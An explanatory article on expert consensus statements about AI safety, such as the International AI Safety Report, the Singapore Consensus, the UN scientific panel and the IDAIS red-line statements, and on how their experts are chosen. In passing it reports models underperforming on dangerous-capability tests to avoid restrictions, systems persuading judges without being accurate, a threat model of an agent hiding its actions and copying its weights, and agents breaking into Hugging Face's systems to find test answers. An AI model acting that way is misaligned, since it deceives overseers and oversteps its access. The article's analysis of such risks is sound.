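# Expert consensus statements on AI safety priorities

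## What these statements are and where they came from

Expert consensus statements on AI safety are documents in which a group of specialists states a shared position on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and often on what to do or study first. They range from scientific assessments of about 200 pages to short calls that the participants sign. The current wave began in November 2023, when governments met for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

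The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Over 100 experts contributed, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised him. One section deals with loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that experts disagree about this risk. Some consider such scenarios implausible. Others think them likely enough, given how severe they could be, to deserve attention now, and some regard even human extinction as a plausible outcome. The report makes no specific policy recommendations on this or any other risk.

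A government can learn from this that the contributors agree that general-purpose AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that current ways of managing risk are improving but remain insufficient. It also gets a list of the decisions it faces. On loss of control, these include how to support developing reliable tests and whether to write rules about the access and permissions that AI systems receive in sensitive places such as energy grids. These decisions remain with the government. In an interview on the day of publication, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

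Those policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave its people exposed if it waits for conclusive data. Doing what most experts accept could help, depending on what the experts have agreed about and whether the measures they accept would work against the danger that turns out to be real.

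### The terms

*General-purpose AI* means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio and colleagues include the familiar language models behind chatbots, as well as image generators and some models that predict the structure of biological molecules. Narrow AI does one job or a few similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. In this vocabulary, a model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as a chat interface and content filters.

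Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a web of simple processing nodes, and feed it very large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") to improve the outputs. Training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and even its developers often cannot predict how or why it acquires a new ability. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it unmonitored. Developers cannot recall these *open-weight* models.

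An *AI agent* acts as well as producing text. It can create files, take actions on websites, use other software and hand parts of a job to other agents, with little or no human oversight. If a customer wants a refund from an airline, a chatbot will draft the letter, while an agent may also find the complaints form, fill it in and send it.

*Misalignment* is a system's propensity to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, the relevant intentions may be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. A system can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, but did not make it more accurate. Misalignment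 can also happen when a model generalizes incorrectly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Neither example amounts to *loss of control*. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require three things at once. The system would need abilities sufficient to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It would need a propensity to use them that way. And people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. An agent with access to a cloud computing account might be able to copy its own weights to another computer, for example, whereas a customer-service chatbot has no means of doing so. Bengio and colleagues leave aside a slower process they call passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important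 decisions that their own control erodes. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities required for active loss of control.

An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, abilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects, before or after its release. Some evaluations are standard question sets. Others, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a task with and without the AI. However, in some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so a good test result may not carry over to real use.

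A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or confine an agent to a closed environment called a sandbox. Each of these can fail. For example, users still sometimes extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, an approach called "defence-in-depth", so that one may work where another fails.

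A *threat model* is an account of how harm would come about that covers who or what causes it, by what steps, and how fast. In one threat model, a novice with bad intentions uses a chatbot to get through the hard parts of making a biological weapon. In another, a misaligned agent with access to a company's servers hides what it is doing and copies itself elsewhere. Having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders could stop the novice but not the agent, while strict limits on what an agent may access would help mainly with the second case. Much of the disagreement about safety priorities arises because people have different threat models in mind.

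### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Researchers drew up lists of AI safety problems on their own initiative in 2015 and 2016, but in 2023 governments commissioned the work. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trace the urgency to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. At the Bletchley summit, the UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the "state of the science" concerning risks from advanced AI. Bengio led the report, which had an initial mandate of one year. The summit's declaration particularly emphasised risks from the most capable, or "frontier", systems, among them misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. It also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

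Bengio's team presented an interim version at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. A panel with representatives of 30 nations, the EU and the UN could comment during the writing. The full version followed in January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. The team published an interim update in October 2025 and argued in an opinion piece for Transformer that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. A second update followed later that year.

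The International AI Safety Report (2026) announced its second full edition in a press release on 3 February 2026, in time for the AI Impact Summit that India hosted later that month. Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. They group the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

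In April 2025, Singapore hosted an international meeting of experts to identify the technical research most worth doing. It published the outcome in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), which builds on Bengio's first report. The organisers wanted to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on which research areas matter, and they called the result a living document, open to further comment.

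*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) revises the 2025 text. It appeared in July 2026, after a second meeting on 18 and 19 May, and lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The 2025 text had grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. The revision adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann added it because, they argue, a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention alone is insufficient. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including giving an agent the least access it needs and keeping it interruptible. Casper and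 Mindermann describe the main text as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document".

The United Nations moved more slowly. In 2024, drafts of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted later that year, proposed an international scientific panel on AI. The resulting Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region of the world, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report has a much wider remit than the International AI Safety Report. Its seven domains include science and health, the economy, the environment, human rights, culture, child safety and security, and it covers the benefits of AI as well as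 the risks.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs deliberately declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The panel has a three-year remit, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, with shorter thematic briefs in between.

Within three months, in September 2026, the panel returned to the subject with a report to the UN General Assembly on AI agents, misalignment and loss of control. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large repository of AI models, during one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said that a misaligned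 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together that summer in a real system. The panel also uses a lower threshold for loss of control than the February report. It counts any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whether or not they eventually regain control.

Signed calls are a separate kind of document. Scientists have issued several, including those of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Governments have begun to write their own. In an open letter signed during the same General Assembly, more than 20 countries stated that AI must remain under human control and asked UN members to explore creating an international institution to govern it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

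The table lists the main documents by date. Governments wrote the last one, so it is not an expert statement.

| Document | Date | Convener | People | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First International AI Safety Report | Interim version May 2024, full version January 2025 | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | Writers, senior advisers and a panel from 30 nations, the EU and the UN | Assessment |
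| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Participants in the April 2025 meeting | Research agenda |
| Two updates to the first International AI Safety Report | October 2025 and late 2025 | Bengio's team | The report's own team | Assessment |
| Second International AI Safety Report | 3 February 2026 | Continues the Bletchley mandate | Over 100 | Assessment |
| Preliminary report of the UN scientific panel | 1 July 2026 | United Nations | 40 | Assessment |
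| Revised Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Singapore | More than 100, from 13 countries | Research agenda, with a companion report on AI agents |
| UN panel's report on agents, misalignment and loss of control | September 2026 | United Nations | The same panel of 40 | Assessment |
| Open letter on human control of AI | September 2026 | The signatory governments | More than 20 countries | Signed call |

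## Reporting what experts think versus saying what should be done

Many of the same people work on the assessments and sign the calls for action. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policy. He has also signed all five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose signatories ask governments for audits, registration and "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system may ever reach. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers to the report, and each has signed several of the five. The two kinds of document therefore differ in what their writers claim, rather than in how cautious or alarmed those writers are.

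A *descriptive consensus* reports what experts believe the evidence shows, including where they differ. A *prescriptive consensus* is a shared call for an action, a rule or a research priority.

### What would make each one wrong

A statement of what experts think can be wrong in two ways. It may misreport their views, for example by calling a view common when only a handful hold it, which a survey of the same experts would reveal. Or it may report their views accurately, but the experts may be mistaken about AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities required for active loss of control. A system permanently escaping its developer's control would have refuted that judgment. Whether the July break-in at Hugging Face counts against it depends partly on how loss of control is defined, since the UN panel's September report sets a lower threshold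 than Bengio and colleagues do.

No survey or experiment can show a prescriptive consensus to be false. In 2023, for example, the signatories of the first International Dialogue asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. That would be a bad request if the money did little for safety, if a smaller share worked just as well, or if other uses of the money mattered more. People's values partly determine whether other uses matter more, so a prescriptive consensus can be mistaken even when every factual claim in it is correct. Conversely, hardening a hospital's computers may be worth doing even if the forecast that prompted it turns out to be wrong.

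### Assessments that stop short of advice

The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel of government nominees, but the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy or regulatory approach. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work. Read strictly, the disclaimer allows for a report that nobody fully agrees with, which is ordinary for a synthesis of research. The figure of "over 100 experts" therefore counts the people who worked on the report, who may not all agree with every sentence.

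The UN panel's members come closer to endorsing their text. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the text represents "a broad consensus" of the 40 members, though no member is expected to accept every point. The panel's mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Tanner and colleagues reported that the co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise the evidence. That fear is understandable in a panel with members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, since a government that disliked a recommendation would have a motive to attack the findings behind it. The concern is about how governments would receive the evidence, and it does not imply that scientists should never give advice.

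In his February interview with Transformer, Bengio spoke partly as chair of the report and partly as a researcher. As a researcher, he gave advice that the report does not contain. He said that an international agreement was in the rational interest of various countries, because each wants the others to follow some rules, and he compared it to the management of nuclear risks.

### The five statements of the International Dialogues

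Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first dialogue in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. At each meeting, Chinese and Western scientists, along with governance specialists, agree on and sign a statement. At the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, they then presented the statement to Chinese officials and company executives.

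Scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, contains their statement and lists its 19 signatories, most of them academics. The signatories warned that people could easily bypass developers' safety filters, that future systems might escape human control, and that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits of the leading developers. They called for any system that crossed a red line to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies.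 They did not say what the red lines were, and the termination demand would be hard to meet for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

**Beijing, March 2024.** The list came five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories called it non-exhaustive and named five lines:

- *Autonomous replication or improvement.* No system may have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
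- *Power seeking.* No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- *Weapons.* No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- *Cyberattacks.* No system may have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception.* No system may have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

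To enforce the list, the signatories proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on an international audit of its AI rules. Developers would have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories again asked both developers and government funders to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. About two dozen people signed, including the chief executives of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance.

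Two regulators could both accept the Beijing list and still disagree about whether a system had gained influence "unduly" or helped a weapon designer "substantially". The line on self-improvement is also vague because it depends on human approval, and according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. An engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day may not have approved them in the sense the signatories meant.

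In the third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Venice, September 2024), more than 30 signatories, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, asked states to consider setting up emergency agreements, a safety assurance framework, and funds for independent research on safety and verification. Under the agreements, national safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and planning for disasters. Under the framework, a developer whose model exceeded a specified threshold would have to submit a *safety case* before deploying it. The signatories defined this as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. They wanted it because they thought testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. The funds would grow to "a significant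 fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, but the statement does not repeat the earlier figure of a third.

The Venice signatories also refined the red lines by proposing *early-warning thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but once a model passed them, a state could require independent experts to approve its safety case before any further training or deployment.

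Deception had become the main subject by the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS site, the statement describes examples of AI systems that already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, including monitoring before and after deployment; verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification; and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing-linked consultancy whose chief executive signed the statement, judged in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of the content echoed earlier statements. It argued that the statement was new in placing the danger in the present as well as the future. IDAIS lists about 30 signatories, including two officials of the China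 Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which advises on policy and sets standards, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

**London, April 2026.** The fifth statement concerns people who misuse AI. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed again, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full text, reproduced by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), the signatories forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected some damage whatever governments did, and expected biological misuse to follow on a slower timeline.

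The signatories' requests are more concrete than those of earlier years. They asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and to write these thresholds into a legal compact because, in the signatories' view, voluntary commitments alone are not enough. They also asked developers to give vetted defenders early access to new models so that the defenders can repair weaknesses before others find them. For biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and the removal of the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models. They cautioned that this filtering is not a durable solution on its own, though it may slow the spread of dangerous biological abilities while researchers develop stronger safeguards.

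| Dialogue | Red lines | Checking compliance | Deception by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | Unnamed; crossing one means shutdown | Independent audits of developers | Not mentioned |
| Beijing 2024 | Five, most of them limits on what a system is able to do | International audit of national rules | A red line of its own |
| Venice 2024 | The Beijing list, with early-warning thresholds below it | Research on ways for states to check developers and each other | Covered only through the Beijing list |
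| Shanghai 2025 | Verifiable limits on what a system does | International body for standards and verification | The main subject, as a present fact |
| London 2026 | None; thresholds for delaying release | National capacity to test for cyber and biological abilities | Not mentioned |

The wording on red lines moved from ability towards conduct between the Beijing and Shanghai statements. Regulators can look for a forbidden ability before a model's release, though the model may hide it. They can establish forbidden conduct only by watching what the system does, sometimes after harm has occurred. Banning an ability is also more likely to rule out useful systems, since a program that can find flaws to repair them can generally find flaws to exploit them.

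The London text shows how signatories can stop using such a line without saying so. In Beijing in 2024, they wanted no system to be able to mount seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In London in 2026, they reported that some leading systems could carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Those abilities are at least close to the Beijing line, but the London signatories did not declare it crossed or argue that it still held. They proposed thresholds for release instead.

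"Verification" also changed meaning. In Venice it meant ways for one country to confirm another's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips. In the London text it means checking the identity of a model's users and mathematical proofs about software. The London text probably differs in this way, and doesn't mention deception, mostly because the meeting was about attacks by people. The signatories still named loss of control as a future risk. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without a terrorist or criminal directing them.

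### Cases on the border

Most of these documents both report what experts think and say what should be done. When it is unclear which a passage is doing, the safest test is to ask what would show it to be wrong.

The "evidence dilemma" rests partly on a descriptive claim, that AI abilities grow faster than knowledge of their risks. This claim would be wrong if good evidence arrived in time, but there are reasons to think it currently does not. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months, and Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become harder. Calling the situation a dilemma also implies that acting early and waiting are both bad, and the two panels differ on this. Bengio and colleagues describe drawbacks to both, whereas the UN panel's summary mentions only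 the danger that evidence will come too late. A minister who read only the UN version would be more inclined to act early, though neither panel advises it.

The dilemma is also less strict than its name suggests, because some measures are temporary and some produce evidence. The London signatories defended delaying releases, arguing that a delay need not be permanent and gives time to assess the risk and repair weaknesses. A government can drop a measure that turns out to be useless, but if it waits and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot undo the release.

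The lists of challenges for policymakers in the International AI Safety Report are harder to classify as description or recommendation. On loss of control, the report lists *how* to support the development of reliable tests and *whether* to write rules on the access that AI systems receive in sensitive places. This wording leaves the decision about rules open but assumes that governments should support the tests. That is a mild recommendation that few would oppose, which may be why it reads as description.

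A stronger case appears in the UN panel's summary, which states that using AI safely to expand human capabilities "requires dedicated investments and policies" that reward innovation while protecting vulnerable people, above all children. Strictly, this is a claim that anyone who wants the result needs the policies. It would be false if countries got the result without them, so the panel can fairly call it a finding. But the panel also chose which goal to name, and most readers will infer that countries should adopt the policies. The forewords to the International AI Safety Report are easier to classify. In one, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power are essential. That is his government's position, and it is not part of the consensus, though it is printed in the same volume as the assessment.

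Casper and Mindermann call the revised Singapore Consensus "not a policy document", yet they put about four pages headed "Research Priorities by Policy Area" before the main report. Like any research agenda, it is prescriptive. It asks funders and scientists to work on some problems before others, such as assessing the risk of loss of control or building secure facilities for tests, and this advice would be wrong if the same money and talent did more good elsewhere. The disclaimer rules out advice on regulation, but for a government that funds research, advice on what to fund may still be policy advice.

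### From "possible" to "do it"

Suppose that experts agree on a danger, and a government wonders whether to adopt a measure against it. DNA screening is a convenient example because the London signatories stated both ends of the argument. At one end is the claim that AI may soon put dangerous biological abilities within reach of people who lack them today. At the other is the call for mandatory screening. Getting from one to the other takes several further premises:

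1. The danger is likely enough to deserve attention, and not merely conceivable.
2. The harm would be grave.
3. Screening would stop a useful share of the attempts.
4. It would cost less than the harm it prevents, counting delays to honest laboratories.
5. No other use of the same effort would do more.
6. Governments have the right to impose it.

The core of this fits in a line. Let *p* be the probability of the attack, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the fraction of the loss that the measure would prevent, and *C* its cost. The measure is worth taking, on this simple reckoning, when

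$$p \times e \times L > C.$$

People who agree that such an attack is possible can still disagree about whether the government should act. Suppose a measure costs 4 units and would prevent 30% of the loss from an attack. Someone who puts the probability of an attack at 2% and the loss at 1,000 units expects a benefit of 6 units, so they should support the measure. Someone who accepts the same loss but puts the probability at 1% expects a benefit of 3 and should oppose it. A third person also puts the probability at 1% but counts the loss to later generations, which raises the loss to 5,000. They expect a benefit of 15, well above the cost.

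Experts on AI can say something about how likely a harm is, and biologists and DNA suppliers about how well screening DNA orders would prevent it. Economists can estimate much of the cost. None of them has special authority on how much weight to give later generations or a laboratory's freedom to order what it likes. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to their severity and likelihood. But a government that considered only severity and likelihood could spend a great deal on measures that do not work.

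People who look at similar facts also rank their aims differently. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More evidence about AI would not necessarily lead these groups to agree, because governments that can neither build nor inspect the leading systems have an interest in gaining the ability to do so.

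### How much evidence is enough

Some philosophers of science have long argued that experts cannot supply only facts and leave values to governments, because scientists make value judgments when they decide that something is a fact.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we demand very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but settle for less when the hypothesis is that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Even if the statistics are the same, we require more evidence about the drug because a mistake could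 kill someone. Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the choice also arises well before the final conclusion, whenever scientists set a threshold for statistical significance, classify an unclear observation or pick a model to extrapolate from. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many tumours they could see. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that people will be poisoned.

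The evidence dilemma also involves a choice between two errors, and AI developers already face it. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would help, but they judged that wrongly leaving out the safeguards could be much worse than adding them unnecessarily. Testers who required positive proof could have reported no established danger from the same results.

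The UN panel faced a similar choice when it stated that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate instructions. This is true, but it is also true of most software and every human employee. By including the statement in a summary for governments, the panel treated the lack of a guarantee as important. There is a good case for doing so with agents that work fast and under little oversight, but that case depends on the consequences of violations, which the statement does not describe.

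Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. He proposed that they assign probabilities and leave others to decide what to do about them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that stating a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that figure. In *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), Gregor Betz suggested that scientists can avoid this objection by widening or hedging a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The risk of error is then too small to require a value judgment.

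The International AI Safety Report often follows Betz's recipe, intentionally or not. Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. That claim is hard to refute, but it is also hard for a finance ministry to use because it gives no probabilities. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this by drawing on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute. More precise figures are more useful but easier to get wrong, so they bring back the choice that the hedging had avoided.

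Betz's reply seems right about what scientists can do but weaker about what governments need from them. The two kinds of consensus remain distinct despite Rudner's argument. Douglas would let values affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not replace that evidence. A panel has no right to report a conclusion just because it wants the conclusion to be true. It can also state the standard of evidence it used, as the companies did in effect when they reported that tests "could not rule out" a danger. Readers who worry less about missing a danger can then discount the finding.

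The signatories in Beijing and Venice were more open about this than most assessors are. They demanded that developers prove safety, so their opponents can see what to object to. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong says scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere should determine what evidence a developer must produce before deploying a system, but concedes that verification cannot take politics out of the technology, including decisions about where to place red lines. If Rudner is right, politics enters earlier, in deciding how much evidence to require.

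## Who is asked: how experts are chosen

Politics may enter a consensus statement when someone decides how much evidence is enough, so it matters who decides. Governments nominate the people who advise on the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio, as chair, picks the people who write it. Singapore's organisers decide whom to invite to their meetings. The UN General Assembly appoints the UN panel by vote. These methods bring in different kinds of people and give them different amounts of power over the text.

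### Nominated by governments

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first safety report. The UN and each nation at the Bletchley summit could each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The rules set no qualifications for nominees. The panel was to meet at least twice per report and comment on drafts, while the chair had the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. After publication, panel members share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice.

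*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) names the 33 people on the panel for the first full edition. Countries nominated 30 of them, and the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated one each. Of the 30 national nominees, 17 worked for a ministry, a state agency or an official advisory body, and only five listed a university as their employer. By July 2025 the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the nominee of the United Arab Emirates was an associate project manager in a government office for AI and the digital economy.

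When governments choose the experts, they tend to pick people they trust and can easily reach. This suits one purpose of the panel, since an official can take the findings to the ministers who will act on them. But it makes the panel's agreement weaker evidence of agreement among scientists. The participation of 30 governments means that their officials had a chance to object to a draft, but it doesn't show that scientists in those countries accept it.

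### The United States and the 2026 report

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists nominees from 30 countries, and the January 2025 edition had the same 30. The number fell to 29 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had no nominee from the United States.

The United States still had a nominee in July 2025. When the new edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but chosen not to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the earlier nominees, did not answer when a journalist asked why. The government may have disliked the content, or it may have wanted to avoid another international project, as it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement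 the month before.

The United States withheld its name from the list of nominating countries for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which commits no government to anything. American researchers still took part. Nine of the 33 people who wrote the report under Bengio worked at American universities, and Bengio and colleagues thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for reviewing it. The science probably lost little, but the government with authority over many of the leading developers no longer has an official whose job includes promoting the findings at home.

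Others have overstated the role the rules give governments. The Singapore Conference on AI called the first edition "backed by 33 governments". The 33 were 30 countries and three international organisations, which took part in the work but did not endorse the result.

### Chosen by a chair or an organiser

Under the 2024 rules, the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and is supposed to draw on a wide range of views. A secretariat advises him. For the 2026 edition, its staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

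Writers have the most influence after the chair. They shared full discretion over the 2026 text with him and took up reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The 24 senior advisers, the government nominees, 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed a draft. No writer worked for a company that builds leading models, so developers could only comment on the draft.

A chair will tend to choose people who have published on the subject and whom the organisers already know. Thirteen of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition had also written for the 2025 edition. Only one of their listed employers, Concordia AI, appears to be based outside Europe and North America. The report's scope also affects who is chosen. The 2025 edition covered bias and the environment, and its writers included Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the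 energy used to train language models. Bengio's team dropped both topics in 2026, and neither researcher wrote for that edition. They may have declined, or the team may not have needed them.

The contributors' views on how dangerous AI is vary more widely. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who doubts it. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Kapoor wrote for both full editions, so he was more directly involved in the text than Hinton. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but dismisses their fears of extinction, is not a named contributor to any edition.

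The organisers of the Singapore Consensus reported that more than 100 people from 11 countries came in 2025, but gave no criteria for inviting them. In 2026 a steering committee of 14 led the work. Casper and Mindermann list a further 94 people as contributors, not counting the writing coordinators and the secretariat. They took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers.

The table sorts the 94, the report's 33 writers, and its 33 panel members by employer. Some placements are approximate because a few organisations fit more than one row.

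| Employer | Advisory panel of the safety report, January 2025 | Writers of the safety report, February 2026 | Singapore contributors, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| Research institutes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Governments and international bodies | 20 | 1 | 14 |
| Companies | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Think tanks, non-profits, campaign groups and similar | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 | 0 |
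| Total | 33 | 33 | 94 |

Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore research agenda, as did staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Unlike the safety report, the agenda therefore had input from people who would have to carry out much of it. These people also had a commercial interest in which research counts as urgent.

The influence of the host and of campaigners shows too. More than a fifth of the 94 worked for Singaporean organisations. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, had seven people in the project: four contributors, one of whom also works at Oxford, a member of the steering committee, a writing coordinator and a member of the secretariat. ControlAI, another campaign group, sent someone in both years.

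It is harder to find a sceptic as prominent as Narayanan or Kapoor at the Singapore meeting. This may not be deliberate, since a researcher who thinks loss of control is a fantasy has little reason to attend a meeting about which research on it should come first. But the "high level of expert agreement" that Casper and Mindermann report is therefore agreement among people who already thought the subject worth a conference.

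### Appointed by the General Assembly

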